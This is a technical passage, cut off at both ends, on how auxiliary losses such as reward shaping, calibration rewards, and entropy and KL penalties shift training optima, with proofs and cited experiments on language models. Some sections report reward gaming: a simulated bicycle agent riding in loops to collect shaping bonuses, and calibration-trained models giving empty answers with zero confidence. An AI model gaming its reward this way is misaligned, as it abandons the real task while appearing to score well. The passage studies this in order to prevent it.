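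Stollenwerk and colleagues propose removing the common shift by subtracting the average token vector from every token vector after each training step. This requires no auxiliary loss and leaves the probabilities and cross-entropy unchanged. In the 221-million-parameter models, the subtraction reduced the average gap across learning rates to 0.06.

### Potential-based reward shaping

In reinforcement learning, an auxiliary reward can add the same amount to every policy's average return, so it does not change which policy is best. An agent moves through states s₀, s₁, s₂, … and receives a reward after each move. Its return is the sum of these rewards, with the reward at step t multiplied by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ is below 1. The primary loss is the negative of the average return.

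When rewards are rare, developers often add bonuses for progress, a practice called reward shaping. These bonuses can change the best policy. In a well-known example, an agent learning to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal earned a bonus for moving closer, and it learned to ride in loops that earned the bonus repeatedly.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, trace several such bugs to the form of the bonus and give a form that avoids them. Choose any function Φ of the state, called a potential, and add

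γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward for each move from s to s′. Over T steps, the discounted bonuses add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + γᵀ⁻¹[γΦ(s_T) − Φ(s_{T−1})] = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀).

Every potential between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels. If Φ is bounded, the term γᵀΦ(s_T) goes to zero as T grows. The bonuses therefore change the return by −Φ(s₀), whatever the agent does. If the bonuses are multiplied by a weight λ, the change is −λΦ(s₀), so the optimum stays the same at every weight.

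Suppose an agent with discount factor γ = 0.9 can go back and forth between states A and B or move from B to a goal. With a plain bonus of 1 for each move from A to B, an agent at B can earn about 4.7 by going back and forth forever, so it will never move to a goal worth less than that. With the potentials Φ(A) = 0 and Φ(B) = 1 instead, the move to B earns 0.9 and the move back earns −1. After discounting, a round trip from A earns 0.9 − 0.9 × 1 = 0.

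*A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that the bonuses around a loop can all be positive. For instance, if Φ = −1 everywhere and γ = 0.9, every move earns 0.1. The discounted total is still 1 for every policy, so looping brings no advantage.

Since shaping adds the same total to every policy's return, it preserves the ranking of all policies. The best policy a network can represent therefore stays the best even if the network can represent only some policies, which a shared minimiser does not guarantee. Ng and colleagues also prove that any change to the reward other than shaping of this form or multiplication by a positive constant can make a suboptimal policy look best in some environment.

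The bonuses still affect learning. Wiewiora, in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, studies agents that learn a Q-value, an estimate of the return, for each action in each state. An agent that receives potential-based bonuses makes the same updates as one that receives none but starts with Q-values higher by Φ, so a good potential acts like a good initial guess of the Q-values.

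The proof holds only if the last term, γᵀΦ(s_T), vanishes or is the same for every policy. This condition can fail when training episodes end after a finite number of steps. Suppose an agent chooses between two final states, one with reward 1 and potential 0, the other with reward 0.5 and potential 1. With γ = 0.9, the second choice is worth 0.5 + 0.9 = 1.4 after shaping, so it wrongly appears better than the first.

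The usual remedy is to set the potential to zero at the end of every episode. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that each move normally subtracts the potential that the previous move added, but no later move subtracts what the last one added. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) applies the same remedy to more complex exploration bonuses.

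Setting the final potential to zero can make the bonuses less useful. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) considers a task whose only reward is for reaching a goal. With a final potential of zero, all episodes that miss the goal have the same return, however close they came. The paper therefore keeps nonzero final potentials to speed up learning, giving up the guarantee that the primary optimum stays in place.

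Potentials that depend on the agent's action as well as its state need a further correction. According to *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025), the agent recovers the best policy only if it adds the potential back to its learned Q-values when choosing an action, because shaping lowers each Q-value by the potential. Another method gradually reduces the bonuses to zero during training.

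Developers also use language models to write reward functions, usually without this structure. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) acknowledges that its generated rewards carry no guarantee and notes that bonuses given at every step can favour long episodes. *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026) instead uses a language model to score states between 0 and 1 and treats the scores as potentials. A bad score can slow learning, but it cannot change the best policy if the theorem's conditions hold.

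Other methods limit the size of a bonus instead of its form. *CDE* (Dai, Song et al., 2025) rewards a language model for answers to which it assigned a low probability. The bonus is capped at a fraction of the task reward, so that it cannot turn a penalty into a reward, and its weight usually decreases during training. The optimum can still shift. Suppose a right answer earns 1, a wrong one earns −1, and the bonus can reach 0.3. A policy that is right 90% of the time and earns no bonus averages 0.8, while one that is right 85% of the time and always earns the full bonus averages 1.0. Still, the method raised scores by about three points on AIME, a mathematics competition, which suggests that better exploration outweighed any harm from the shift.

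### A calibration reward with a threshold

An auxiliary term can also leave the optimum in place when the two losses conflict, if the primary incentive is always stronger. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri et al., 2025) proves this for a reward that trains language models to state their confidence.

The model gives an answer and a confidence q between 0 and 1. Let c be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The primary reward is c, and the auxiliary loss is the Brier score, (q − c)². At weight λ, the total reward is c − λ(q − c)².

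If the answer has a probability p of being right, the expected Brier score is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p).

The score is lowest at q = p, so the best policy is to state the true probability. This costs nothing on the primary task, because c does not depend on q. The best expected reward for the answer is then

p − λp(1 − p).

The Brier score can still influence which answer the model gives, because a surely wrong answer with confidence 0 gets a perfect score and an honest attempt at a hard question does not. The choice of answer is unaffected only if the expected reward rises with p everywhere. Its slope is 1 − λ + 2λp, which is lowest at p = 0, so the condition is λ ≤ 1. Damani and colleagues put the weight on correctness instead and require it to be at least 1, which is equivalent.

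| Probability of being right | Reward at λ = 0.5 | Reward at λ = 1 | Reward at λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.12 | 0.04 | −0.12 |
| 0.4 | 0.28 | 0.16 | −0.08 |
| 0.6 | 0.48 | 0.36 | 0.12 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

At λ = 2, an answer that is certain to be wrong scores better than any answer with less than a 50% chance of being right, such as one with a 40% chance. Some regularised linear programs have a similar threshold, and regularisation weights below it leave the solution unchanged.

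In the extreme case, training uses only the Brier score. Damani and colleagues tried this on a model they had already trained for accuracy. The model learned to give empty or trivial answers with confidence 0, and its accuracy fell to zero.

The logarithmic score, −log q for a right answer and −log(1 − q) for a wrong one, also rewards honest confidence, but no positive weight λ guarantees that the primary optimum stays in place. When the stated confidence q equals the probability p of being right, the slope of the expected reward is 1 − λ log((1 − p)/p), which goes to minus infinity as p approaches 0. For every positive λ, an answer that is sure to be wrong therefore earns a higher expected reward than one with a small enough chance of being right. A smaller λ reduces this threshold but does not remove it. The threshold is about 65% at λ = 1 and about 0.012% at λ = 0.1.

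Damani and colleagues tested both scores at λ = 1 on a toy task in which a model saw up to five draws from an unknown distribution and predicted the next one. The model could also give an invalid answer with confidence 0. With the logarithmic score, it learned to do so nearly every time, and its accuracy was 0%, compared with 34.4% with the Brier score.

This collapse did not occur on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. Accuracy there was 59.5% with the logarithmic score and 62.1% with the Brier score. Damani and colleagues suggest that the collapse depends on the data and the size of the model.

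Training on correctness alone gave 63.0% accuracy on HotpotQA, compared with 62.1% with the Brier score. Adding the Brier score reduced the calibration error, the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy, from 0.37 to 0.03. The test had about a thousand questions, so the difference in accuracy could be due to chance, but the improvement in calibration is far too large for that.

One variant lost more accuracy outside its training domain. Damani and colleagues fine-tuned this model on 500 examples with written analyses of uncertainty before reinforcement learning on mathematics problems. Its accuracy on other kinds of questions was 43.8%, compared with 50.9% without the fine-tuning and 52.5% for training on correctness alone. The model often found the right answer in its reasoning but then wrote an unrelated number in the answer field. A one-line warning against this in the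 prompt raised accuracy to 49.8%, so most of the loss came from a formatting habit rather than a preference for wrong answers.

Lee and Lee (2026), in *RL-ARC*, found that adding the Brier score lowered accuracy within the training domain as well. They trained three models on mathematics problems with and without it. Accuracy on mathematics fell from 56.9% to 54.8% for Qwen2.5-7B, from 66.6% to 66.0% for Qwen3-8B, and from 59.5% to 52.1% for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model.

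These results do not contradict the theorem, which concerns the best answer to each question separately. A real model uses the same parameters for every question, so improving one answer can make another worse. Suppose one parameter setting gives a model a 50% chance of being right on each of two questions, and a second setting gives it chances of 90% and 5%. The first setting has the higher average accuracy, 50% against 47.5%. But at λ = 1 the expected reward for each question is p², where p is the chance of being right, and this averages 0.25 for the first setting and 0.41 for the second. In this example, the calibration term changes the optimum at any weight λ above about 0.14.

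The Brier score also changes how strongly training favours correctness. At a fixed confidence q, an increase in p raises the expected reward 1 − λ(1 − 2q) times as much as it would without the Brier score. At λ = 1 this factor is 2q, so at a confidence of 10% the same increase in p raises the expected reward only a fifth as much. This could slow progress on hard questions and may explain part of the lost accuracy, but neither paper tests this.

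## Entropy and KL penalties in reward maximisation

Adding the Brier score with a weight of up to 1 does not change which answer is best. Similar thresholds arise when the primary loss is linear and the permitted solutions form a region with flat sides, as in reward maximisation over policies.

For an agent that makes a single choice among n actions, a policy is a list of n non-negative probabilities that add up to 1. With two actions, the possible policies form a line segment, and with three, a triangle. The average reward is the sum of π(a)r(a) over the actions, where π(a) is the probability of action a and r(a) is its reward. This sum is linear in the probabilities, so maximising it is a linear program, and at least one solution is always at a corner, meaning a policy that always takes the same action.

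When the agent makes many decisions in a row, the average return is linear in the discounted share of time it spends in each state taking each action. The return is not linear in the policy, because earlier actions affect which states come later. Müller and Cayci recall that with finitely many states and actions, the possible shares form a polytope, the higher-dimensional version of a polygon. The problem is therefore still a linear program.

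A linear function has no curvature, so μ = 0 and the curvature bound does not limit the shift. The first-order formula also fails, because the gradient of f is not zero at the corner and only the constraints keep the solution there.

The nonzero gradient makes a different bound possible. Suppose f satisfies the Hölderian error bound with α = 1, so that f rises by at least c per unit of distance from its nearest minimiser, and let d be that distance. If G is again the most that g changes per unit of distance, the earlier inequality becomes cd ≤ λGd at θ_λ. For λ below c/G, this holds only if d = 0, so the mixed minimum is also a minimum of the primary loss.

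### Exact regularisation

Optimisation theorists call regularisation exact when, for any small enough weight on the auxiliary loss, the optimum of the mixed loss is still an optimum of the primary loss. Suppose a policy chooses between two actions whose rewards differ by 1, and let p be the probability that it takes the worse one. Up to a constant, the primary loss is p. Let the auxiliary loss be g = ½[p² + (1 − p)²], which is lowest when the two actions are equally likely. The mixed loss p + λg has slope 1 − λ at p = 0, so for every weight λ up to 1, the best policy never takes the worse action. At λ = 2, it does so 25% of the time.

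*Column Partition based Distributed Algorithms for Coupled Convex Sparse Optimization* (Shen, Hu and Kammara, 2020) reviews the general condition for exact regularisation in convex problems. If f is allowed to rise slightly above its minimum, the lowest attainable g can fall below its lowest value among the minimisers of f. The rate of this fall per unit rise in f is a Lagrange multiplier. Regularisation is exact at small weights if and only if this rate is finite, and the threshold weight is 1 divided by the rate. In the two-action example, letting f rise by δ permits p = δ, which lowers g by about δ, so the rate and the threshold are both 1.

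A curved primary loss such as f = θ² fails this condition unless g is flat at the minimum. If f is allowed to rise by δ, θ can move by √δ, so when g has a slope at the minimum, the rate at which g can fall as f rises is infinite at δ = 0.

Shen and colleagues prove that a positive threshold exists if f is convex and piecewise linear, the constraints are linear, and g is convex, finite and grows without limit in every direction. The theorem does not give the threshold's value, and calculating it requires solving the original problem first.

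*Average-Case Thresholds for Exact Regularization of Linear Programs* (Friedlander, Kubal and colleagues, 2025) therefore analyses the average threshold when the primary loss has random coefficients. In one example, the primary loss is −c·x, the penalty is ½‖x‖², and x lies in a cube with n coordinates between −1 and 1. Each coefficient c_j is drawn from a standard normal distribution. The paper shows that the expected threshold is at least 1/(4n), whereas an earlier worst-case bound gives only a constant divided by n².

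The cube is easy to check because each coordinate stays at its corner value as long as λ is at most |c_j|, so the threshold is the smallest |c_j|. For n = 100, this averages about 0.012. The new bound guarantees 0.0025, while the earlier one averages about 0.00006. The threshold shrinks as n grows because the primary loss is more likely to barely depend on at least one coordinate.

The threshold also depends on the shape of the region. For matching d workers to d jobs, where n = d², Friedlander and colleagues show that the expected threshold is at least about 1/(2n^(3/4)). With ten workers, this bound is about 0.016.

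### Entropy bonuses

The entropy of a policy is the average of −log π(a) over the actions it takes. It is zero for a policy that always takes the same action and largest for one that picks uniformly at random. Developers add an entropy bonus to the reward so that an agent keeps trying different actions. Up to a constant, adding this bonus is the same as penalising the policy's KL divergence from the uniform policy. Papers often write the weight of the entropy bonus as τ and the weight of a KL penalty as β, but both are the λ of the mixed loss.

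Entropy regularisation is never exact, because the slope of the entropy is infinite at a deterministic policy. With a reward gap of 1, taking the worse action with a small probability p lowers the expected reward by p and adds an entropy bonus of about λp·log(1/p). The bonus is larger than the loss whenever p is below e^(−1/λ). The best policy under the regularised objective therefore sometimes takes the worse action, though very rarely when λ is small.

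The exact optimum is the softmax of the rewards divided by λ, a special case of a formula derived below. With two actions whose rewards differ by 1, the worse action has probability 1/(1 + e^(1/λ)), which is also the average reward lost. The table compares this loss with the value bound and the simplified bound, which is λ·log 2 here. The last column gives the loss under the quadratic penalty.

| λ | Reward lost, entropy | Value bound | Simplified bound | Reward lost, quadratic |
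|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.000045 | 0.000050 | 0.069 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.0067 | 0.0080 | 0.14 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.35 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.58 | 0.69 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.38 | 1.33 | 1.39 | 0.25 |

At λ = 0.1, the simplified bound is about 1,500 times the loss, but the full value bound is only 10% too large.

Müller and Cayci prove that the lost reward also shrinks exponentially when the agent makes many decisions. It shrinks like exp(−Δ/λ), up to a power of 1/λ, where Δ is the smallest drop in return, over all states and suboptimal actions, from taking one suboptimal action and then acting optimally. They also prove a lower bound of the same form.

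The exponential rate helps only when λ is well below the gap Δ. In the two-action problem, the lost reward is Δ/(1 + e^(Δ/λ)). For a given λ, this loss is largest, at about 0.28λ, when Δ is about 1.28λ. A bound that holds for every gap must therefore be proportional to λ, as the simplified bound is.

The exponent of 1/λ in the upper bound can also be large. It equals the divergence of the best policy from the reference policy, divided by 1 − γ, where γ is the discount factor. With two actions in each state, a single best policy, a uniform reference and γ = 0.99, the exponent is about 69, so the upper bound is informative only at very small weights.

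In their proof, Müller and Cayci show that the optimum with a KL penalty of weight λ is the policy that unregularised natural policy gradient would reach at time 1/λ, starting from the reference policy. Natural policy gradient measures the size of a step by how much it changes the policy's probabilities, and the result holds in the limit as the steps become infinitely small. In that limit, stopping early has exactly the same effect as a KL penalty. As training time increases, the probability of a suboptimal action eventually decays exponentially.

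As λ goes to zero, the regularised policy approaches the optimal policy with the lowest divergence from the reference, so a vanishing penalty selects among equally good solutions here too. With an entropy bonus, the limit over several decisions depends on the later choices each action leads to. *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (Belomestny, Naumov and colleagues, 2025) describes the limit as approximately uniform over the best actions, which is right for a single decision but not generally for several. Suppose two actions have equal returns, but only the first leads to one further choice between two equally good actions. With γ = 0.9, the limiting policy takes the first action about 65% of the time, because the later choice earns an extra entropy bonus.

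### The optimum of a KL-penalised reward

For a language model, the reference policy π_ref is usually the model before reinforcement learning. The penalised reward is

J(π) = E_π[r(y)] − λ KL(π‖π_ref),

where E_π is the average over answers y drawn from π, and the KL divergence averages over the same answers.

To find the optimum, define a new distribution

π_λ(y) = π_ref(y)·exp(r(y)/λ)/Z,

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. The divergence of any policy π from it is

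KL(π‖π_λ) = E_π[log π(y) − log π_ref(y) − r(y)/λ] + log Z = log Z − J(π)/λ.

Rearranging gives J(π) = λ log Z − λ KL(π‖π_λ). The first term does not depend on π, and the second is zero when π = π_λ and negative otherwise. The unique optimum is therefore π_λ, as *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) also shows. When the reference is uniform, π_λ is the softmax policy that is optimal under an entropy bonus.

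At this optimum, the ratio between the probabilities of two answers is their ratio under the reference model multiplied by exp((r₁ − r₂)/λ). The same reward gap can therefore change the answers' probabilities by very different amounts, depending on their probabilities under the reference model.

If a right answer has a reward of r and a wrong one has a reward of 0, the odds of being right at the penalised optimum are e^(r/λ) times the reference model's odds. The table shows the resulting success rates starting from two reference models, one that is right 10% of the time and one that is right one time in a million.

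| r/λ | Odds multiplied by | Success rate from 10% | Success rate from one in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7.4 | 45% | 0.0007% |
| 5 | 148 | 94% | 0.015% |
| 10 | 22,000 | 99.96% | 2.2% |
| 14 | 1.2 million | over 99.99% | 55% |
| 20 | 490 million | over 99.99% | 99.8% |

The rare answer has a probability of at least one half when r/λ is at least log(999,999), or about 13.8. With r = 1, this requires a weight λ of at most about 0.072. The value bound gives about the same threshold. Conditioning the reference model on being right gives a reward-maximising policy whose divergence from the reference is log(1,000,000), also about 13.8. The simplified bound on the lost reward is therefore about 13.8λ, which is below the maximum possible loss of 1 only when λ is below about 0.072.

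Dymetman recommends choosing a target success rate instead of a penalty weight λ. A target of 90% requires λ = 0.23 if the reference model is right 10% of the time and λ = 0.45 if it is right half the time. If the model is already right 90% of the time, it needs no training. The same weight therefore has different effects in experiments with different starting models.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on deep learning theory, notes that a whole sequence can have an extremely small probability even when every token has a nonzero probability. If each token of a 1,000-token answer has probability 0.5, r/λ must be about 693 for that exact answer to become likely. But many wordings can be right, and for a right-or-wrong reward only their total probability matters.

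An entropy bonus without a reference model has a much stronger effect on language because it treats every string of tokens as equally likely beforehand. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and one acceptable answer of 100 tokens, the ratio of reward to entropy weight, r/λ, must exceed about 1,080 for the optimal policy to give that answer more than half the time. If λ is larger than this allows, the optimal policy produces mostly random strings, although a short training run that starts from a pretrained model may never get close to that optimum.

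A reference that moves during training weakens the penalty. If a developer repeatedly trains to the optimum and makes the result the new reference, each round multiplies the probabilities by exp(r/λ) and renormalises them, so k rounds give the same result as one round at weight λ/k. With r = λ = 1, the answer that started at one in a million becomes more likely than not after 14 rounds.

### Concentration on a few answers

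*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) notes that a KL penalty is an entropy bonus plus a linear reward of λ·log π_ref(y). It proves that if the reference policy gives every action a nonzero probability, the optimum does too, and concludes that the policy cannot collapse onto a few actions.

The optimum under a KL penalty can give an answer a probability that is nonzero but negligible. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash et al., 2025) argues that mode collapse is often the correct solution of the penalised problem. With a penalty weight of λ = 0.001, a reward difference of 0.01 makes one answer about 22,000 times as likely as another with the same reference probability. Entropy bonuses have the same effect.

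Answers with equal rewards keep their relative probabilities from the reference model at every KL weight λ. If one right answer is 1,000 times as likely as another under the reference model, lowering λ does not narrow the gap. To make them equally likely, the rarer answer's reward must be higher by λ·log(1,000), or 0.69 at λ = 0.1. GX-Chen and colleagues use this condition in a method that raises the rewards of good but rare answers. They report more diverse outputs from language models and a model for molecular design, without a loss of quality.

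For right-or-wrong rewards, the optimum approaches the reference model conditioned on the answer being right as λ goes to zero. Dymetman warns that a real network may not be able to represent that distribution. In a toy experiment, the model generates three tokens from a vocabulary of three, and an answer is right if the first and last tokens match. The model's third token depends only on the second, so the model cannot represent all nine right answers in the same proportions as the reference model.

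At r/λ = 5, gradient ascent put 97% of the probability on the three sequences that repeat a single token. At r/λ = 100, it put 99.6% on just one of them. Some concentration is unavoidable for a model that must be right nearly every time, but collapsing onto one sequence is avoidable. A mixture of all three would be equally accurate and closer to the reference model, so it has a higher penalised reward. The optimiser therefore failed to reach the best policy the model could represent.

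### Evidence from language-model training

Developers differ on whether to keep the KL penalty. It is used partly to limit the exploitation of errors in a learned reward, which matters less when a program checks each answer against a known solution. Dymetman cites two 2025 papers that drop the penalty for long chains of reasoning. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), the technical report on a large open-weight model, reports that the best penalty strength varies by domain and that a weak penalty or none can improve performance in mathematics.

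In the most detailed comparison, *A Comedy of Estimators*, Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematics problems with KL weights of 0.05, 0.1, 0.3 and 1. Lower weights gave higher accuracy in the set-ups that trained stably. This fits the closed-form optimum, where a reward of 1 for a right answer multiplies its odds by 2.7 at λ = 1 and by 490 million at λ = 0.05.

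The study also shows that the penalty implemented in code may differ from the one in the formula. Computing the KL divergence exactly would require a sum over all possible answers, so developers estimate it from samples. The simplest estimate is log(π/π_ref) for the sampled answer. Another, called K3, is ρ − 1 − log ρ with ρ = π_ref/π, computed for each token. Both average to the right value, but their gradients can be wrong.

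Developers can subtract the KL estimate from the reward or add it to the loss. If they add it to the loss, automatic differentiation ignores how the parameters affect which answers the model samples. For the simple log ratio, the remaining gradient averages to zero because the probabilities always add up to 1, so the term adds noise without moving the optimum.

| Estimate and position | Average gradient | Result in training |
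|---|---|---|
| Log ratio in the reward | Correct | Stable, most accurate |
| Log ratio in the loss | Zero | Unstable at several weights |
| K3 in the reward | Wrong | Partial or complete collapse at every weight |
| K3 in the loss | That of KL(π_ref‖π) for each token | Stable, less accurate |

The popular algorithm GRPO uses K3 in the loss. This minimises a different auxiliary loss, so the closed form does not describe its optimum. For Qwen at λ = 0.05, the correct gradient raised accuracy by a relative 6.21% on mathematics and 19.06% on college physics, chemistry and biology. For Llama, the gains were 15.94% on mathematics and 3.65% on science. *DeepSeek-V3.2* also corrects the bias in the K3 estimate's gradient.

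A penalty too weak to move the optimum noticeably can still stabilise training. Shah and colleagues also tested asynchronous training, in which the model learns from answers that older versions of it produced. Without a penalty, training Qwen3-4B on arithmetic puzzles was unstable. A penalty with a weight of 0.005 stabilised it when the log ratio was in the reward or K3 was in the loss, but not in the other two set-ups. At this weight r/λ is 200 for a reward of 1, so under the closed form the optimum loses almost no reward on any question that the reference model can realistically answer, and the benefit must come from the path of training. Shah and colleagues add that regularly resetting the reference model can close the performance gap between training with and without the penalty.

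*Target Policy Optimization* (2026) reports a similar benefit in small models trained from scratch. When the only reward came at the end of a task, reducing the KL weight from 0.04 to zero made GRPO's error rise during training instead of falling. The penalty kept the model near the version that had just generated the training answers. Because that version changes as the model trains, the result is evidence for limiting each update, but little evidence for staying near the original model.

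How much a KL penalty harms training depends on how good the original model is, because the penalty keeps the trained model close to it. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) studies this theoretically for models that search for paths through a graph. The penalty preserves some of the variety in the original model's paths but lowers training accuracy. It also holds back valid steps that had a low probability under the original model. The paper suggests that this is why some researchers find the penalty helpful and others find it harmful.

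Evidence on variety in real models comes mostly from repeated attempts at the same question. *The Choice of Divergence* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning often raises the accuracy of a single attempt but lowers the chance that at least one of many attempts is right. It proposes replacing the usual KL penalty with other divergences. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead attributes the loss of variety to the reward objective, which a KL penalty only opposes. It proposes dividing each outcome's reward by that outcome's probability.

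When rewards are right-or-wrong, the exact KL-penalised optimum cannot do worse than the reference model over many independent attempts. It raises the chance of a right answer on every question that the reference model sometimes gets right and sometimes wrong, so it also raises the chance of at least one right answer in any number of attempts. If a trained model does worse than its reference over many attempts, it has become less likely to answer some questions correctly. Shared parameters, imperfect optimisation or a penalty with the wrong gradient could each cause this, and changing λ might not correct it.

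## Gradient conflict and the update rules built on it

When two losses share parameters, a step that lowers one can raise the other. Researchers check for this during training by computing the cosine between the two gradients. They call a negative cosine gradient conflict, and they have designed many update rules that respond to it.

### When a mixed step lowers the primary loss

A gradient step on the mixed loss moves the parameters by −η(∇f + λ∇g), where η is the step size. To first order, the primary loss changes by

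−η(‖∇f‖² + λ∇f·∇g) = −η‖∇f‖(‖∇f‖ + λ‖∇g‖cos φ),

where φ is the angle between the two gradients. Away from the stationary points of f, a small step therefore lowers f exactly when

‖∇f‖ > −λ‖∇g‖cos φ.

This always holds if the gradients agree. If they conflict, it holds only if the primary gradient is longer than the part of the weighted auxiliary gradient that points against it.

Conflicting gradients therefore don't always mean that a step harms the primary task. In the one-parameter example, with f = (θ − 10)² and g = θ², the cosine between the gradients is −1 everywhere between 0 and 10. With λ = 0.1, a small step from θ = 5 still lowers f, because the primary gradient has length 10 and the weighted auxiliary gradient has length 1. At θ = 9.5 the lengths are 1 and 1.9, so the step raises f. Small steps switch from lowering f to raising it at the minimum of f + λg, where θ ≈ 9.09.

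A similar condition covers steps that are not tiny. Suppose that ∇f changes by at most L times the distance moved, and that η is at most 1/L. Then a mixed step lowers f by at least

(η/2)(‖∇f‖² − ‖λ∇g‖²).

Wherever the primary gradient is longer than the weighted auxiliary gradient, the step lowers f at any angle.

### Why distinct minima force complete conflict

If the cosine between the gradients of f and g stays above −1 wherever both gradients are nonzero, then every stationary point of F is a stationary point of both f and g. For positive λ, the two gradients at a stationary point of F are either both zero or point in exactly opposite directions, and the cosine condition rules out the second case.

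The assumption fails whenever f has a minimum with positive curvature in every direction and g has a nonzero gradient there. For small λ, the mixed loss then has a nearby minimum where the gradients of f and g are nonzero and point in opposite directions, so their cosine is −1. Convex losses with distinct minima also violate the assumption, because a minimum of the mixed loss can't be a stationary point of both.

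A training run may show no sign of this at first. Take f = x² + y² and g = (x − 1)² + y², whose minima lie one unit apart. The cosine is −1 only on the line segment between them. With λ = 1, gradient descent from (0.5, 1) moves straight down towards (0.5, 0), and the cosine changes along the way:

| Position | Cosine between the gradients |
|---|---|
| (0.5, 1) | 0.6 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 0 |
| (0.5, 0.1) | −0.92 |
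| (0.5, 0) | −1 |

The gradients of the two losses point in the same direction for the first half of the distance, but the run ends with a primary loss of 0.25 instead of 0. Increasing conflict late in training can simply mean that the run is approaching the mixed minimum.

### A bound on the primary gradient

A bound on the auxiliary gradient limits how far from stationary the mixed minimum can be for f. Suppose that at every setting

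‖λ∇g‖² ≤ m‖∇f‖² + ζ², with m below 1.

At any stationary point of F the two sides of the comparison involve the same length, since ‖λ∇g‖ = ‖∇f‖. Substituting this gives

‖∇f‖² ≤ ζ²/(1 − m).

*Optimization with Access to Auxiliary Information* (Chayti and Karimireddy, 2022) applies this condition to the difference between the gradients of a target loss f and a helper loss h. Setting h = f + λg gives the version used here.

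The constant m allows the auxiliary gradient to be large where the primary gradient is also large. The constant ζ bounds the scaled auxiliary gradient where ∇f is zero, so it can't be smaller than ‖λ∇g(θ*)‖. In the one-parameter example with λ = 0.1, the condition holds with m = 0.1 and ζ² = 4.44. The primary gradient at the mixed minimum therefore has length at most 2.22, and its actual length is 1.82. If f also satisfies the PŁ condition with constant μ, the excess primary loss is at most ζ²/[2μ(1 − m)]. In the example, this bound is 1.23 and the true excess is 0.83.

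The condition also describes a whole run. Adding up the guaranteed decreases over T steps shows that the average of ‖∇f‖² along the run is at most

[ζ² + 2(f(θ₀) − f(θ*))/(ηT)]/(1 − m),

where θ₀ is the starting point. Longer training shrinks the term with T but not the term with ζ².

Chayti and Karimireddy prove that such a floor exists for a method that takes one gradient step on f and then K − 1 steps on h. For some pairs of losses, the average squared primary gradient stays on the order of ζ² however long training lasts, even when the two losses have identical curvature and the gradients are noiseless. For example, let f = ½θ² and h = ½(θ − ζ)². With K = 10 and small steps, θ settles near 0.9ζ, although the minimum of f is at 0.

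Their remedy removes the bias by using h only to track how the gradient changes. At a reference setting θ₀ they compute both gradients, and nearby they step along

∇h(θ) − ∇h(θ₀) + ∇f(θ₀).

In the example, this equals ∇f(θ) exactly. In general, the error is at most δ‖θ − θ₀‖, where δ bounds the difference between the two Hessians. With noisy gradients, a running average replaces the correction ∇f(θ₀) − ∇h(θ₀).

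The helper can then have a completely different minimum from f, provided its curvature is similar. In linear and logistic regression, the Hessian depends on the inputs but not on the labels, so unlabelled data from the same distribution as the labelled data can serve as a perfect helper when given arbitrary labels. The method suits auxiliary data whose only advantage is that they are cheap to collect. It does not help a developer who wants a low auxiliary loss for its own sake, because it discards what is distinctive about the auxiliary gradient.

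### Ignoring the auxiliary gradient when it conflicts

A simpler way to protect the primary loss is to use the auxiliary gradient only when it agrees with the primary gradient. Du and colleagues proposed stepping along

∇f + max(0, cos φ)∇g,

or, in the version they mostly used, along ∇f + ∇g if the cosine is non-negative and along ∇f otherwise.

The dot product of this direction with ∇f is at least ‖∇f‖², because the auxiliary gradient contributes only when its dot product with ∇f is positive. With exact gradients and small enough steps, each step therefore lowers f unless ∇f is already zero, and the limit points are stationary points of f. The paper's proposition is stated for local minima, but its proof establishes only stationarity.

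In the example with two minima one unit apart, the rule follows the mixed path from (0.5, 1) down to (0.5, 0.5), where the cosine reaches zero. It then drops g and goes straight to the primary minimum at the origin.

The rule does not guarantee how quickly training progresses. Du and colleagues constructed a case in which the auxiliary gradient agrees with the primary gradient but leads training into a nearly flat region of f, where progress is slow. They also proved that the resulting update need not be the gradient of any loss, so there may be no objective whose minimum describes where training ends.

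The rule also fails to make full use of the auxiliary loss when f has many minimisers. In the straight valley from earlier, f = (x + y − 2)² and g = x² + y². Starting from (4, 0), very small steps with the yes-or-no version reach the valley floor at about (2.26, −0.26). The run stops there, although the minimiser with the lowest g is at (1, 1).

Blocking conflicting steps can keep a run at a poor local minimum. In the earlier double-well example, the left-hand well has an excess primary loss of about 0.2. An auxiliary loss g = −θ with weight 1.5 pushes a run out of that well and into the better one, where it settles with an excess of 0.10. Leaving the left-hand well means going uphill on f, so the gradients conflict and the rule would block the step. Du and colleagues acknowledged this possibility but did not observe it in practice, and suggested that it is less likely in networks with many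 parameters.

Reinforcement learning experiments tested the rule in small grid worlds, with a teacher that helped at first but later steered agents towards rewards that no longer existed. After 10,000 steps, agents that used the rule scored about 3 points, compared with slightly above 1 for agents that learned from reward alone and about 1 for agents that also always imitated the teacher. When the teacher was perfect, the rule did worse than adding the reward and teacher gradients, because noise made them appear to conflict.

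### Projecting out the conflicting part

Instead of discarding a conflicting gradient, one can remove only the part that conflicts. The projection of ∇g perpendicular to ∇f is

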